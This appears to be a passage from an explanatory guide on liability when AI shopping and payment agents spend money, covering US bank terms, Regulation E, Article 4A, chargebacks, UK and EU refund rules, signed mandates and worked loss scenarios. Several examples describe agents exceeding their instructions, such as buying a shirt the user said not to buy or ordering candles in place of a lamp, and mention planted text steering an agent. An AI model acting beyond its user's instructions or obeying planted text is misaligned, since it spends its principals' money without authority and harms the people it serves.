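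### What the banks wrote into their terms

In November, several banks tried to use new contract terms to make customers responsible for what their AI agents do. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) describes terms, effective November 24, that let the bank treat a request from an outside AI tool as if it came from the customer. 송 (2026), in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*, reports that Citi's new terms apply the same rule to everything an agent does, even after it is hacked, and that PNC and Citizens have made similar changes. Collins (2026), in *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*, summarizes the banks' message to customers as "they're on their own."

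These terms have limits because a consumer can't sign away rights under the law behind Regulation E. They add little to the existing rule when an agent makes a mistake using a password the customer gave it. They go beyond that rule when a thief steals the password from the agent's provider. CFPB staff guidance from 2021 classed a transfer as unauthorized when a hacker obtains the login from a third party, and if that guidance is right, a contract can't change it.

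Regulators have reportedly begun looking at whether banks' liability policies on agents are unfair (PYMNTS, *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies*, 2026). Wells Fargo's May agreement already made customers solely responsible, "unless prohibited by applicable law," for a delegate's transactions, including ones they "did not want or intend."

AI agent companies could also be liable. Regulation E puts the bank's duties on a company that gives a consumer a way to pay from a bank account, if the company neither holds the account nor has an agreement with the bank that does. Whether this applies to a particular company depends on how its agent connects to the account.

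### Sixty days or two

The deadline for returning an ACH debit depends on whose account was debited. A consumer's bank can return an unauthorized debit up to 60 days after settlement, once the customer signs a declaration that it was unauthorized. The time limit for the consumer's own claim against the bank starts on the date of the account statement, so the consumer may still have a claim after the bank can no longer return the debit.

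If the collecting company sent a debit as a business payment, the firm's bank has to deliver the return by the opening of business on the second banking day after settlement. For example, if an unlisted company pulls $900 from the firm and the debit settles on Monday, the return has to arrive by Wednesday morning, so the firm has to report the debit by its bank's cutoff on Tuesday. After that, the firm's bank can ask the collecting company's bank to take the debit back, or make a claim under the network's rules for up to a year, but it may not want to do so over $900.

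The best argument for a debit block is that a firm that reads its statement even once a week will often be too late to dispute an unauthorized debit, while a consumer who reads a monthly statement will usually be in time.

### Article 4A and the declined second approval

Transfers that a business sends come under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every state has adopted. The firm pays for any transfer it authorized. It can also have to pay for one it didn't authorize, if three conditions hold:

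- The firm and the bank agreed on a security procedure for checking payment orders.
- The procedure was commercially reasonable.
- The bank accepted the order in good faith and followed the procedure and the firm's written instructions.

A judge decides whether a security procedure is commercially reasonable, considering the customer's usual payments, its stated wishes, the alternatives the bank offered, and the procedures similar banks and customers use. A customer that turns down a reasonable procedure and chooses a weaker one must accept the payments that pass the weaker one if it agreed to do so in writing.

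Choice Escrow, a Missouri company that handled money for property sales, declined in writing when its bank, BancorpSouth, offered dual approval. In late 2009 Choice asked whether the bank could block foreign wires to guard against a scam it had read about. The bank couldn't, and recommended dual approval again, which Choice again declined. The following March, thieves used an employee's stolen login to wire $440,000 to Cyprus. A federal appeals court decided in 2014 that Choice had to bear the loss, despite its argument that one of its two authorized employees was often out of the office.

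Banks can also lose these cases. In 2012 another appeals court found a bank's security procedure commercially unreasonable after thieves took $588,851 from Patco, a construction company in Maine. The bank's software had scored the transfers as very risky, but nobody at the bank looked at the scores or called Patco.

A firm that lets an agent prepare payments should accept dual approval if its bank offers it, and check that the requirement covers online transfers. Under Wells Fargo's May agreement, customers waive any two-signature requirement for electronic transfers, so a rule that two people must sign checks would not stop one user from sending money online.

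Under Article 4A, a customer can escape liability by proving that the loss wasn't caused by anyone it had entrusted with payments, or by anyone who got access or information from a source it controlled. This exception is unlikely to help a firm whose agent has its own bank login, because the firm gave the agent that access. A customer must also object within one year after the bank reports the payment, and some courts enforce a shorter period in the account agreement.

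| Situation in the US | Who probably bears the loss | How settled the answer is |
|---|---|---|
| A thief uses a consumer's stolen card number | The issuer or the merchant, above a small amount | Settled |
| A consumer's agent exceeds its instructions with a card or login it was given | The consumer, until the bank gets notice | Settled for human delegates; likely but untested for software |
| Planted text steers a consumer's agent | Unclear | Open |
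| A thief steals a consumer's login from the agent's provider | The bank, above a small amount | CFPB staff guidance supports this; some banks' new terms don't |
| A firm's agent sends a bad transfer with its own login | The firm | Mostly settled |
| A thief steals a firm's login from the agent's provider | The firm, if the bank's procedure was reasonable and the bank followed it | Open whether the provider is a source the firm controls |

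### Britain and the European Union

Consumers in Britain and the EU get unauthorized payments back faster. Banks generally have to refund them by the end of the next business day, and customers have up to 13 months to report them. The customer bears at most £35 of the loss in Britain or €50 in the EU, unless the customer committed fraud or was grossly negligent. A bank could argue that giving a password to an agent against its terms was gross negligence.

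Britain also protects people who are tricked into sending money themselves. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse victims of these scams up to £85,000, minus an excess of up to £100, usually within five business days. The scheme covers consumers, small charities and businesses with fewer than ten employees that meet a financial test. It applies when someone deceives the customer, so a claim would be harder to make if the scammer deceived only the agent. It doesn't cover payments an agent makes by mistake when no scam is involved.

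Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether the payee's name matches the account number before a transfer, and warn the customer if it doesn't. This would catch many false invoices if a person sees the warning.

Merchants have no firmer answers than customers do. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* reports a survey of 100 senior finance and risk managers at British online retailers. Far more of them were paying attention to agents than had the standards or guidance they needed. The industry group says liability is unresolved and wants the Mills Review, a study by Britain's financial regulator, to address it.

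### Disputing an agent's purchase

When a cardholder disputes a charge, the issuer can take the money back from the merchant's bank through the card network. This is called a chargeback. The merchant can accept it or send evidence against it, and if the two banks still disagree, the network decides. Cardholders usually have about 120 days to dispute a charge, but Visa allows only 75 for charges without a valid authorization, such as forced captures, so the firm should dispute those first.

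The dispute has to fit one of the network's categories. Fraud means that neither the cardholder nor anyone with permission made the purchase, so it is often the wrong category for an agent's purchase. An owner who gave the agent the card should describe what happened accurately and choose a category that fits, such as a duplicate charge, a wrong amount, a missing delivery or a refund that never came. If the agent ordered the wrong thing and the shop delivered it as described, there may be no category that fits.

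Banks can't easily judge whether an AI agent exceeded a customer's instructions. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) describes a discussion at The Clearing House's annual conference in November about how a bank could verify what a shopper had delegated, since it may see only what the agent spent. Aaron Painter, who runs the identity company Nametag, says in Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* that once customers have authorized an AI to act, banks hold them responsible.

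According to the article, American Express is the only card provider that covers incorrect purchases by AI. An owner who chooses a card for this cover should check which agents and purchases qualify. For everyone else, the shop's return policy is usually the better option. European and British consumers can also cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, but US law provides no general right to do this.

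### What a signed mandate proves

A signed mandate could give the bank some of the information it lacks about what the owner asked for. It can prove that the holder of a particular key approved specific limits and that nobody has changed them since. If the mandate allows $200 and the merchant charges $240, the owner has strong evidence that the charge exceeded the approved limit.

The same signature helps the merchant when the charge is within the limits. In the camera demonstration, a $50 request became an $80 mandate. A user who disputed the $80 charge would face a valid record of having approved it. To show that the mandate exceeded the request, the user would need the original instruction, which the agent's provider holds, and a record of what the approval screen displayed.

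A mandate also doesn't prove that the user understood it, that nobody had steered the agent before the user signed, or that the goods arrived. If the provider signs on the user's behalf, the signature shows only that the provider vouched for the user's consent.

In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel illustrates the problem with a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders it anyway. The retailer records the order, the agent's provider records the instruction, and the payment service records the charge. All three records can be accurate, yet none connects the charge to the task. If the agent used a token that the user approved weeks earlier, the retailer had no way to know about the instruction not to buy.

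Luitel argues that the evidence has to link the user's account, the particular agent and the task, include limits written for that task, and follow the purchase across every company involved. Someone also has to check the limits before each action, and later changes to the records have to be detectable. In the shirt example, the user would approve a structured version of the request that allows 15 minutes of searching but no purchase.

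Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in the US Senate in July 2026. The bill would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records, and would have NIST identify or develop standards for verifying that a user delegated authority. Luitel points out that it doesn't expressly require records that connect across companies. Until such records are required, the owner should keep a dated copy of each instruction, because the provider, which holds the other copy, has its own interest in the dispute.

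### Six banks and a warning

In September, Bank of America, Capital One, NatWest, ING, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB Bank published a joint report on shopping agents, described in a Reuters account in The Express Tribune, *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026). The banks said customers were enthusiastic about agents, but the technology was advancing faster than industry standards and consumer protections. Customers feared an agent would buy the wrong thing, overspend or lose their money to a scam, and they didn't know who to turn to if that happened.

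The banks identified two practices directly relevant to refunds. Some agents ask for card details and type them into websites, and some might steer customers toward payment methods with weaker protection. The banks want companies to disclose when an agent is involved in a transaction, to be more open about how agents make decisions, and to safeguard customers' data. They also want shoppers and merchants to be free to choose among services that work together.

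Disclosure would probably help most with disputes, because the issuer would know that an agent had made the purchase, though not what the owner had asked for. Banks also have an interest in the rules, since they handle the complaints and sometimes pay the refunds.

The Reuters account quotes no reply from an agent maker or a card network. Their existing features, such as Muse's purchase approvals and Visa's checks on each charge, make a bad purchase less likely but don't determine who refunds it.

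### A $180 purchase nobody wanted

Suppose the owner asks the agent for a desk lamp, and the agent instead uses its own card to order $180 of candles from the same shop. The office manager notices an hour later, freezes the card and phones the shop. If the shop cancels the order before shipping, it never captures the payment and the firm loses nothing.

If the candles have already shipped, the firm returns them and perhaps pays $12 for postage. If the shop doesn't take returns, the firm probably loses the full $180, because the agent had permission to use the card and the shop delivered what the agent ordered. A consumer with an ordinary credit card would be in the same position, but a consumer in Britain or the EU could normally cancel the order.

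Other facts would change the result. If the shop's confirmation shows $180 but it collects $207, the firm can dispute the extra $27 as a wrong amount. If a thief copied the card number and bought the candles, the purchase is fraud, and a US consumer with a credit card would owe at most $50. If text planted in the shop's own listing led the agent to order, the owner could accuse the shop of deception, but would need the agent's log to show it.

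### A $9,000 transfer to the wrong account

In the second case, a scammer emails the firm false bank details for a supplier. The agent puts the new account number in a $9,000 ACH payment, and the owner releases the payment on Tuesday afternoon without checking it against the firm's records. The payment settles on Wednesday, and the office manager notices the problem that morning.

The firm should phone its bank immediately and ask it to reverse the payment and to contact the recipient's bank directly to request a hold on the money. The reversal has to arrive by the following Wednesday, and it will probably fail if the scammer has emptied the account. The firm should also report the fraud to the FBI the same day. In 2024, the FBI's recovery team got banks to freeze $561.6 million of the $848.4 million at stake in the cases it took up, or 66%. The firm should also notify its insurer, since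 policies often require prompt notice.

The firm's own bank almost certainly doesn't owe a refund, because the owner authorized the payment. The recipient's bank is unlikely to owe one either. Studco, a building-products company, sent $558,868 to a scammer's account after a similar email and won a judgment for that amount against the credit union that held the account. A federal appeals court reversed the judgment in 2025 because the credit union hadn't actually known that the name and account number didn't match. The firm can sue the scammer if anyone can find them. Meanwhile, it still owes the real supplier $9,000, on top of the $9,000 it sent to the scammer.

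If the agent had instead confused two genuine suppliers and sent the $9,000 to the wrong one, the firm would very likely get it back. The firm could request a reversal, and a supplier that knows it isn't owed the money would have little excuse for keeping it.

If a consumer's agent sent $9,000 using a shared password, recovering the money would depend on whether the consumer had already told the bank that the agent no longer had permission. A British firm with six employees could claim the equivalent of $9,000 from its bank if a scammer had deceived the owner. If the agent had released the payment on its own, the firm would first have to persuade the bank that deceiving the firm's software counts as deceiving the customer.
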